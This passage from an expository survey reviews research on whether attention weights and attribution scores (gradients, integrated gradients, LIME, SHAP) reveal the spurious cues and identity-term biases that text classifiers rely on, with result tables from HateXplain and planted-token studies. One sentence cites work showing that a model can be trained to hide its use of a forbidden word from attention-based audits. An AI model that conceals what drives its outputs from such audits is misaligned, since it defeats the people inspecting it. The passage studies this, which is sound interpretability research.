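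Zayed and colleagues also looked at which token received the most attention in two harmless Wikipedia comments. In one, addressed to someone called Dan, the top token was "Dan" for both the ordinary BERT network and the one trained with EAR, but "Wikipedia" after scaling. In the other, RoBERTa's top token changed from "Emilia" to "article". This looks like a shift from a gender cue to the topic, but two examples are weak evidence. Scaling also affects the ranking only indirectly, because multiplying all the raw scores by the same positive constant never changes their order within a head. The top token can change only if later layers receive different vectors or the average over heads comes out differently.

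### Training attention to match human judgement

One can also train attention to fall on particular words, rather than making it wider or narrower in general. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 English posts. Annotators had labelled each post normal, offensive or hateful and marked the words that justified the label. For offensive and hateful posts only, Eilertsen and colleagues penalised the squared difference between the attention from CLS in one BERT head and the annotators' marks.

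| Measure | Ordinary BERT | With trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with marked words (IoU F1) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.762 | 0.714 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.709 | 0.718 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.757 | 0.835 |

The explanations became far more plausible but not clearly more faithful. Their overlap with human judgement quadrupled, while two measures of faithfulness gave mixed results. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the prediction suffers when the most-attended words are removed, fell slightly. The other measure, which tests whether the highlighted words alone are enough for the prediction, improved from 0.057 to −0.013 (lower is better).

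The bias scores were mixed. BNSP AUC rose, which indicates that the classifier missed fewer hateful posts about identity groups, but BPSN AUC, which reflects false alarms on harmless posts that mention a group, barely changed. The annotators' marks may be part of the reason. In a hateful post, the name of the group under attack can be one of the words that justify the label. A penalty that draws attention to the name there doesn't teach the classifier that the same name is harmless elsewhere, and the training signal contains no marks for normal posts.

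Eilertsen and colleagues got similar results whichever head they trained and with any layer from 6 to 11. BERT-base has 144 heads, and the other 143 could still pass on any information that helped the classification. A developer who inspected only the trained head would therefore see a sensible list of words even if the rest of the network relied on a spurious cue.

### Auditing with a score that training has changed

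Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues measured how well attention works as a warning sign and how it changes after this kind of training. For 16 variants of attribution methods, they checked whether the identity term's attribution score correlated with the change in the prediction when they swapped the term. Attention did better than gradient methods that average positive and negative contributions, but worse than the best methods, which included occlusion (removing the word and observing the output). Attention therefore gives some information about how much a classifier relies on a word that is already under suspicion.

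Attribution scores were less useful for choosing between classifiers. The researchers ranked seven versions of BERT, one ordinary and six debiased, by the average attribution score of the identity terms. None of the attribution methods consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping the terms in a few hundred validation texts. Debiasing can change how a network distributes attention, so the same attention weight may mean different things in two networks.

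They then trained BERT with a direct penalty on the attribution scores of listed identity terms. Attention was among the more successful scores to penalize, reducing several measures of bias with little loss of accuracy. But attention became much worse at detecting bias in the networks trained this way. Its correlation with the effect of swapping terms dropped substantially, while occlusion's correlation hardly changed. A developer who has used attention to reduce bias therefore needs a different method to find the bias that remains.

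## Whether attention weights show what a classifier used

Since 2019, researchers have argued about whether attention weights, even when nobody has trained them to avoid particular words, show what a classifier used.

The first experiments used an older and simpler design than BERT. A bidirectional LSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word, called a hidden state, that also reflects the surrounding words. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, adds up the weighted states and passes the sum to the output layer. Each word therefore has one attention weight, whereas in BERT it has many, so if attention weights can explain any classifier's predictions, they should explain this one's.

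### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two conditions for attention weights to be a faithful explanation. The weights should rank words much as other measures of importance do, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

For the first condition, they compared attention with the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and with occlusion, which they call leave-one-out. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words alike and 0 when they are unrelated. These are the averages for each dataset's positive class:

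| Dataset | Attention and gradient, with LSTM | Attention and occlusion, with LSTM | Attention and gradient, without LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

A τ of 0.38 means that the two rankings agree on about 69% of word pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Long texts contain many irrelevant words that are ranked more or less arbitrarily, which lowers τ. But this noise also affects the gradient and occlusion rankings, and they agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. Agreement with attention was much higher in the last column, where Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately.

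"Attention is not Explanation" also tested whether changing a trained classifier's attention weights, while keeping its hidden states fixed, would change its output. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference, even when one word had held much of the weight. The paper then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the alternative weights favoured "was", but the classifier's score was 0.01 with either set. Such alternatives existed for a large share of the texts. The main exception was the records of patients with diabetes, which probably contain a few words that determine the label. Moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

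So even if "Spielberg" has the highest weight in a review, the prediction may not have depended on the name. But the experiment doesn't show that "waste" was unimportant either. An LSTM's hidden state for "was" can contain information about "waste" a few words away, so the classifier may still have used "waste" under the alternative weights, through the hidden state at another position.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deleted hidden states by setting their attention weights to zero and rescaling the others to add up to 1, then checked whether the predicted class changed. Their classifiers sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, and in the main design the final attention layer assigned weights to whole sentences. Deleting the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than deleting a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts across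 four datasets, neither deletion changed the predicted class. In just 8% to 12%, deleting the top sentence changed the class but deleting a random one did not.

They also deleted items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. In every network whose encoder mixed information between words, a gradient ranking needed fewer deletions in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In networks without an encoder, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

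Attention weights carry some information about importance, but a developer who reads only the ten highest-weighted words can miss the cue the classifier used. Zeroing the attention weight on a name can't rule out that the classifier used the name, because the encoder has already copied information about it into neighbouring positions. Ruling that out requires removing the name from the text itself.

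### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, disconnecting them from the part of the network that computes them. No trained network had produced the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own.

The simplest test was to give every word the same weight and retrain the classifier. If accuracy barely drops, the classifier didn't need attention, and its attention weights can't explain much about its decisions. This test ruled out two news datasets, where the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) fell by less than 0.01. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) was borderline.

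They then retrained the ordinary network with eight random seeds to see how much the weights vary by chance. On SST, the weights were fairly stable. For patients without diabetes, they varied so much between seeds that Jain and Wallace's alternatives looked less remarkable.

The third test used attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word independently of its neighbours. For the fourth, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete LSTM as an adversary, to reproduce the original model's predictions while attending to different words. They also used the adversary's attention weights to guide the simpler network. The table gives F1 scores.

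| | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

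The simple network classified better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights aren't arbitrary. It did much worse with the adversaries' weights on three of the four datasets. But the adversaries themselves classified well, scoring 0.823 on SST and 0.906 on IMDb even with substantially different attention, so a real network can make the same predictions with other weights.

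The guide test gives moderate support for using attention to list possible spurious cues, since attention tends to favour words that predict the label, and spurious cues are among them. However, the test shows only that the LSTM's attention weights help a second, simpler network, not that the LSTM itself used the highlighted words. The weights may also leak the LSTM's prediction to the simple network. The LSTM processes the whole text before it assigns weights, so it could give more weight to pleasant words in reviews it classifies as positive and to unpleasant words in those it classifies as negative.

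The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations between attention weights and other measures convincing, and confirmed that alternative weights exist. Jain and Wallace accepted that a prediction can have several valid explanations. They still disagreed, mainly about whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. Detecting a spurious cue requires a faithful explanation, and by that standard the 2019 experiments favour the sceptics.

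### What the weight leaves out

An attention head multiplies each weight by a vector, and a large weight on a tiny vector contributes almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for token *i* as

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

where $f(x_j)$ is token *j*'s value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They propose measuring a token's contribution by the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of the weight alone. Here is an invented example with two tokens and vectors of two numbers:

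| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Its length | Weighted vector | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 |
| Spielberg | 0.20 | (3, 4) | 5.0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 |

The full stop has four times the weight of "Spielberg", but its contribution is less than a tenth as long.

When Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through pre-trained BERT, the token that separates passages received large attention weights but had short vectors. Its weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 across heads and texts, compared with −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary words. Raw weights are therefore most misleading for special tokens and punctuation. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors but not larger weights, so a ranking by raw attention may understate the contribution of an uncommon name relative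 to a common word.

Heads need somewhere to put attention they have no use for, because the weights must add up to 1. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies this effect in diffusion language models, gives the argument in one inequality. The length of a head's output can't exceed the weighted sum of the value vectors' lengths:

$$\lVert o_i \rVert \le \sum_j a_{ij} \lVert v_j \rVert$$

If most of a head's attention goes to tokens with very short value vectors, its output is close to zero and the layer leaves token *i* almost unchanged. A heat map would still show those tokens as the most important in the text, even though the head has almost no effect.

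Vector length is an incomplete measure too, because it ignores direction. Suppose the output layer in the example multiplies the two numbers by 4 and −3 and adds the results to get the score. "Spielberg" then adds 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so the whole score of 0.32 comes from the full stop, which has the shorter vector.

Attention weights can also mislead because earlier layers mix information between words. By the last layer of a transformer, the vector at the position of "film" may consist largely of information from "Spielberg". If CLS attends mainly to "film" in that layer, the heat map highlights a harmless word instead of "Spielberg". One remedy is to trace attention back through all the layers. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), scores computed this way agree better with gradient and word-deletion scores than raw weights do, and methods that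 combine attention with gradients generally outperform attention alone.

Attention weights can also encode the classifier's prediction. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, added the same four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDb review. Their network computed attention weights from the whole review but could assign them only to these four tokens and the first five words. Since the added tokens were identical in every review, they should have received almost no weight if attention showed which words indicated sentiment. Instead, the network placed 68.0% of its attention on "A" in positive reviews and 93.4% on "B", "C" and "D" in negative ones. It had determined the sentiment while computing the weights and encoded the result in which tokens received them.

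Bai and colleagues suggest that the network chose "A" for positive reviews because its word vector happened to lie slightly closer to "good" than to "bad". The design encouraged this behaviour, since the opening words of a review are often a poor guide to its verdict. The result also varied with the encoder placed after the attention layer. With a more complex encoder, the added tokens received 85.2% of the attention in negative reviews but only 17.0% in positive ones. Still, the experiment shows that a highlighted word may encode the network's answer, while the evidence for that answer lies in words that received no attention.

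### A planted cue that attention missed

None of the 2019 experiments had a known right answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) designed one that did in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, using 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, so nothing in the original text could predict them. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. Any classifier that did better than chance had to use the articles.

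An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy on a task where the articles completely determined the label. Only 8.6% of its attention fell on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, and the average over eleven training runs was 10.3%. A developer reading the heat maps would not have noticed the articles, probably because the LSTM had carried information about them into its representations of neighbouring words. Attention can therefore miss a cue even when a few words settle the label, although Jain and Wallace's diabetes result might suggest that it works in such cases.

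In a second version, the articles matched the label only in the first half of each review, while those in the second half were all "a" or all "the" at random. Over eleven runs, the useful articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. One network attended only to the useful articles, but given the variation between runs, that was partly luck. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the two halves, the useful articles received 12.0% on average, about the same as the useless ones.

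The networks in these tests were not trained to produce misleading attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that developers can train a model to place little attention on a forbidden word while still using it to classify text.

### Attention trained on human highlights

Researchers have also trained attention to match the words that people consider important. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) published *HateXplain*, the dataset of highlighted posts that most of this work uses. They averaged the annotators' highlights and applied a softmax to get target weights. Posts labelled normal have no highlights, so their target is equal attention to every word. The network then learns the labels and the target weights together.

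Several later papers changed the method. Kim, Lee and Sohn's masked rationale prediction (2022) trains the network to fill in missing highlights before training it to classify. Eilertsen and colleagues trained a single BERT head. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) returned to recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, and added a second recurrent layer to compute the attention, so that neighbouring words get similar weights. In the table, overlap means agreement with the human highlights (IoU F1), and higher values are better in every column.

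| Network | Accuracy | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Overlap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.130 | 0.447 |
| BERT, Mathew and colleagues' targets | 0.698 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 | 0.120 | 0.424 |
| BERT, masked rationale prediction | 0.704 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 | 0.141 | 0.479 |
| BERT, one trained head | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 | 0.539 | 0.417 |
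| Recurrent, ordinary attention | 0.621 | 0.653 | 0.662 | 0.668 | 0.167 | 0.278 |
| Recurrent, Mathew and colleagues' targets | 0.629 | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.674 | 0.222 | 0.281 |
| Recurrent, second attention layer | 0.650 | 0.734 | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.230 | 0.310 |

(Eilertsen and colleagues reprint the 0.636 as 0.691, which looks like a copying slip from the column beside it.)

All three methods that used highlights raised BERT's bias scores on BPSN and BNSP, and two also raised its subgroup AUC. But these gains did not depend on how closely the model agreed with people. Masked rationale prediction had the best bias scores, although its overlap with human highlights was only 0.141, barely above ordinary BERT's. The BERT version with by far the highest overlap had the lowest subgroup AUC of the four.

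Agreement did not make attention faithful either. The clearest evidence comes from comparing attention on the same network with LIME, a method that alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. For ordinary BERT, removing the words attention highlighted lowered confidence about as much as removing the words LIME highlighted (0.447 and 0.436). After training on Mathew and colleagues' targets, the drops were 0.424 for attention and 0.500 for LIME, so attention had become the worse guide to which words the network relied on.

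Eilertsen and colleagues also varied how strongly the training rewarded agreement. Overlap rose from 0.019 with no reward to 0.572 with the strongest, while subgroup AUC stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 and the F1 score hardly changed. If the trained head showed what the whole classifier relied on, one would expect such a large shift to affect the classifier's decisions more.

The predicted probabilities for individual posts did sometimes change. In one hateful post, which compared refugees to rabid foxes, the head's attention moved after training to the words annotators had marked. The probability of "hate speech" rose from 7% to 39%, but "offensive" remained the most likely label at 60%.

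The highlights don't reflect a single standard of human reasoning. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report an agreement of 0.49 between HateXplain's annotators on which words to mark, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They retrained the networks with several versions of the highlights, including words that any annotator had marked, graded scores and a random selection. Eilertsen and colleagues' method reached an overlap of 0.557 when trained on the random selection, compared with 0.539 when trained on majority highlights. The methods section describes the random tokens only as randomly sampled, so they may have come from the whole post or just from the words that annotators had marked. If they came from the whole post, the overlap score would be very weak evidence that a network had learned people's reasons.

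Their results allow a rough check of whether agreement and faithfulness rise together. The correlation between overlap and comprehensiveness is about −0.1 across the ten English configurations they list, and about 0.77 across nine configurations on a Portuguese dataset of comments about politicians. So the two can rise together, and the Portuguese annotators also agreed more with each other (0.62). But these are few data points with one random seed each, and Eilertsen and colleagues found that comprehensiveness on the Portuguese data had a standard deviation of 0.114 between seeds.

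Comprehensiveness is itself an imperfect measure. Zhou and colleagues point out that if either of two words is enough to trigger a label, removing just one changes nothing, so the test wrongly counts that word as useless.

Agreement with human annotators fails as a test of explanations when the classifier relies on a spurious cue. No annotator would highlight "the" in a beer review, so a perfectly faithful explanation of Zhou and colleagues' classifier would get close to the lowest possible agreement score.

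### Tests on language models

The experiments from 2019 to 2021 mostly used networks that few developers would choose today. More recently, researchers have studied the same question in generative language models. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) casts doubt on whether attention maps count as evidence of how these models reason about individual tokens.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this by changing attention directly. In GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models, they added a constant to the raw attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. This raised attention to these tokens by 16% to 24% but did not improve the models' use of earlier context. Context use did not change in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA, and there was some sign of harm in the larger LLaMA. In OPT, gains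 and losses cancelled out.

At 16 of the 21 distances they tried, however, Dangal and Shakya found that replacing prepositions in OPT's input hurt its predictions more than replacing the same number of content words. Changing the weights and changing the words therefore gave different results for the same tokens, and the result from changing the words is closer to what a developer wants to know about a cue.

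The models are small and at least two years old, and the LLaMA results come from two random seeds. The researchers confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, but measured its effects at 40 to 90 positions back. Changing all heads at once could also hide opposite effects in individual heads, which only tests on single heads would reveal.

Attention may still be useful for ranking words in such models if the score draws on more than one layer. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) score each input token by how consistently it receives the highest attention across layers. They report faithfulness comparable to that of more complex methods, with 22% less graphics memory and 30% less delay. A developer could use such a score to narrow a long text down to a few suspect words with little computation, but would then have to change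 those words to find out whether the prediction depends on them.

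## Gradient and perturbation scores tested on planted cues

Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradient and occlusion scores, which belong to the larger families of gradient methods and perturbation methods. Perturbation methods remove or mask words. Both families need a trained classifier, one text and one label, and return an attribution score for every token. Different methods often give different scores for the same prediction, and planted cues can be used to test which scores identify the words a classifier relies on.

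### How each score is calculated

The simplest score uses the gradient alone. Let $x_i$ be the vector of token *i* and $f(x)$ the logit, the classifier's raw score for a label before it becomes a probability. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$ contains one number for each component of $x_i$, the rate at which the logit changes as that component changes. The user has to condense these numbers into one score, for example by taking their L2 norm, the length of the gradient vector:

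$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert_2$$

For a gradient of (0.6, −0.8), the L2 norm is 1.0 and the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, is 1.4. The mean is −0.1, because the two components largely cancel. Norms are never negative, so they can't show whether a word raises or lowers the label's score.

Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each component of the gradient by the matching component of the word's vector and adds up the results:

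$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

Both scores use the gradient at a single point, which is a problem when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero, although *x* accounts for the entire output.

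Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual text:

$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient, 0.5, times the distance, 2, gives a score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and the user can check whether the steps were fine enough by comparing the scores' total with that difference.

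The user also has to choose the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend vectors of zeros, although no real word has such a vector. With this baseline, they found that a question-classification network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It makes many copies of the text with random words removed and records the predicted probability for each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results:

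$$\min_w \sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = \exp\bigl(-D(x, z)^2 / \sigma^2\bigr)$$

Here *z* is a list of ones and zeros marking which words remain in a copy, $f(z)$ is the probability for that copy, and *D* measures its distance from the original. The weight $w_i$ is the score of word *i*. The user decides how many copies to make, how quickly their influence falls with distance (σ), how many words may have a non-zero weight, and what replaces a removed word.

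Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. One explanation gave weight to "Posting", a word from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

SHAP takes its definition of a fair score from game theory. Imagine revealing the words of a text one at a time and noting how much the expected output changes with each. The result depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. For a text with *M* words, in the notation of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, that comes to

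$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all the words and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the words in *S* are known. A sentence of 20 words has more than a million such subsets. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the scores with the same kind of regression as LIME, but with different weights for the altered copies. In a four-word text, copies with one or three words left get a weight of 0.25 each, and copies with two words left get 0.125. LIME gives the most weight to nearly complete texts, whereas this version of SHAP gives nearly empty ones just as much. Even with sampling, SHAP takes many runs of the classifier, and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) gives this cost as the reason why few researchers have studied it on classifiers built from large language models.

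The definition of $v(S)$ doesn't specify how to treat a word as unknown. One option is to replace it with words drawn independently of the rest of the text, which can produce odd sentences. Another is to average over words that would plausibly appear there. If a classifier relies on "Eastwood" and ignores "Clint", the second option still gives "Clint" credit, because seeing it makes "Eastwood" likely to follow. The first option gives a word that the classifier ignores a score of zero, so it is better suited to finding spurious cues. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this choice is often the most consequential one in methods of this family.

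### One function, several rankings

Methods can disagree even when each works as intended. Suppose a text has two tokens, and each token's vector is a single number. The table shows each token's scores under two functions, with a baseline of (0, 0) for methods that need one.

| Method | $3x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 5) | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 3 and 5 | 1 and 0 |
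| Integrated gradients | 3 and 5 | 1 and 0 |
| SHAP | 3 and 5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the first function, the output is more sensitive to $x_1$, but $x_2$ contributes more to the total because its value is larger. The gradient therefore ranks $x_1$ first, while the other three methods rank $x_2$ first.

The second function comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), $x_1$ is the smaller number and alone determines the output, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. SHAP switches the inputs on one at a time, and because neither has any effect without the other, they share the credit equally. The researchers considered the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

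Changing the baseline can have the same effect as changing the method. Sarpong and Commey use the function $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), which resembles a shortcut that needs two words together. Integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0.5 when the baseline is (0, 0). If the baseline is changed to (1, 0), the scores become 0 and 1, because only the second input differs from the baseline. If a baseline vector resembles one of the words in a cue, that word can likewise get a score near zero.

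Such disagreements are common in practice. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Planting a cue and checking that the classifier uses it

Scoring methods can disagree about the same word, which can make an explanation useless to a developer looking for spurious cues. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence containing the name "eastwood" that a BERT classifier had labelled. The name got the highest score in the sentence from the gradient L2 norm, the lowest from gradient times input and LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. These scores may conflict less than they appear to, because the lowest score from a signed method can be strongly negative, and a norm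 can't distinguish strong influence for a label from strong influence against it. But a developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names could still find scores that seemed to confirm the suspicion and others that seemed to contradict it.

Nobody knows what the right score for "eastwood" was. Bastings and colleagues therefore planted cues in three datasets: film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews about ten times as long (IMDb), and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They used three kinds of cue, made of special tokens that did not occur in the original texts:

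- A single token: "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- A token in context: "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a third special token also appears in the text.
- An ordered pair: "#0" followed by "#1" means label 0, and the reverse order means label 1.

To make a synthetic text, they took a random text from the dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label to match the cue. Adding these texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also put one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that a single token did not predict the label.

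They then checked that the classifiers had learned the cue. On test sets where every text contained the cue, BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7% and an LSTM's at least 99.8%. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in these texts could have been used to predict the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

These checks are slightly weaker for the token in context. Every synthetic test text contained the third token, so a classifier that used only "#0" or "#1" would also have scored 100%. The stray tokens in the training data made the classifier less likely to learn that rule but did not rule it out.

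### How often the planted cue came first

Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked tokens. They looked at the top token for a single-token cue and the top two for the others, so a precision of 0.50 on a two-token cue can mean the method found one of the two tokens every time. They did not test SHAP. Each cell in the tables lists SST-2, IMDb and toxicity in that order. All integrated gradients figures use logits, and the LIME figures use 3,000 altered copies in which the "unknown word" token replaces removed words.

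| BERT | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.38 / 0.45 | 0.42 / 0.41 / 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
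| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 / 0.28 / 0.36 | 0.27 / 0.47 / 0.46 | 0.14 / 0.27 / 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 |

| LSTM | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.56 |
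| Gradient times input | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.80 / 0.95 |
| LIME | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.66 |

On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient was the simplest method and by far the best, finding nearly every planted token even in the long IMDb reviews. The mean of the same gradients found fewer than half, so how a gradient is turned into a single number matters as much as the choice of method. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used means, had earlier found a planted token in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

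Integrated gradients did poorly on BERT with the zero baseline that their inventors recommend for text. Their precision was identical to that of gradient times input, so averaging gradients along the path from the baseline to the input did not improve it. For the single-token cue planted in IMDb, changing the baseline from zeros to BERT's mask token raised precision from 0.59 to 0.99, while changing it to the padding token lowered precision to 0.28. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely made a difference.

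Integrated gradients was also the only method whose results depended much on whether the calculation started from logits or probabilities. For BERT on the toxicity data, with the mask baseline and a single token, precision fell from 0.69 with logits to 0.27 with probabilities. This happens because the gradient of a probability *p* is the logit's gradient multiplied by $p(1 - p)$. At any one point this factor is the same for every token, so it doesn't change a ranking by plain gradients. Integrated gradients adds up gradients from many points with different values of *p*, so the factor changes how much each point counts and can reorder the tokens.

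The LSTM results reverse the order of the methods. The gradient norm scored about 0.5 on all the two-token cues and 0.37 on the single token in the toxicity data, while gradient times input found the single token every time. The norm's failures on the token in context are probably errors, because the third token probably did affect the LSTM's output. LIME, which removes words and reruns the classifier, found both tokens considerably more often than the norm did. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward unchanged alongside its output, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

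Methods that found a simple cue did not always find a harder one. For the LSTM on IMDb, the precision of gradient times input dropped from 1.00 for the single token to 0.35 for the token in context. A developer would have had to read down to position 212 in the ranking, on average, to find both parts of that cue. LIME had a precision of 0.77 on the same cue with BERT, but its average depth was still 97. It placed one token near the top in most texts but could leave the other far down the list.

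LIME's precision also depended on its settings. With BERT, its precision on the single-token cue in the toxicity data was 1.00 using 3,000 altered copies but 0.67 using 100. Replacing removed words with the mask token instead of the "unknown word" token lowered its precision on the token-in-context cue in SST-2 from 0.88 to 0.62.

### What the planted tokens leave open

These results are a strong reason to start with the gradient's L2 norm when looking for a cue of one or two words in a BERT classifier. It is less certain how far they extend to natural cues. Every figure comes from one trained network and one run, and all the texts are in English.

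The planted tokens also determine the label without exception when they appear in the right combination, whereas a word like "gay" in a toxicity dataset also appears in many harmless comments. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises planted-token tests for covering only such extreme cases. The tokens are also new to the vocabulary, so their vectors have no meaning from pre-training, unlike the vector of a real name. This could particularly affect gradient times input, whose score depends on the word's vector as well as the gradient.

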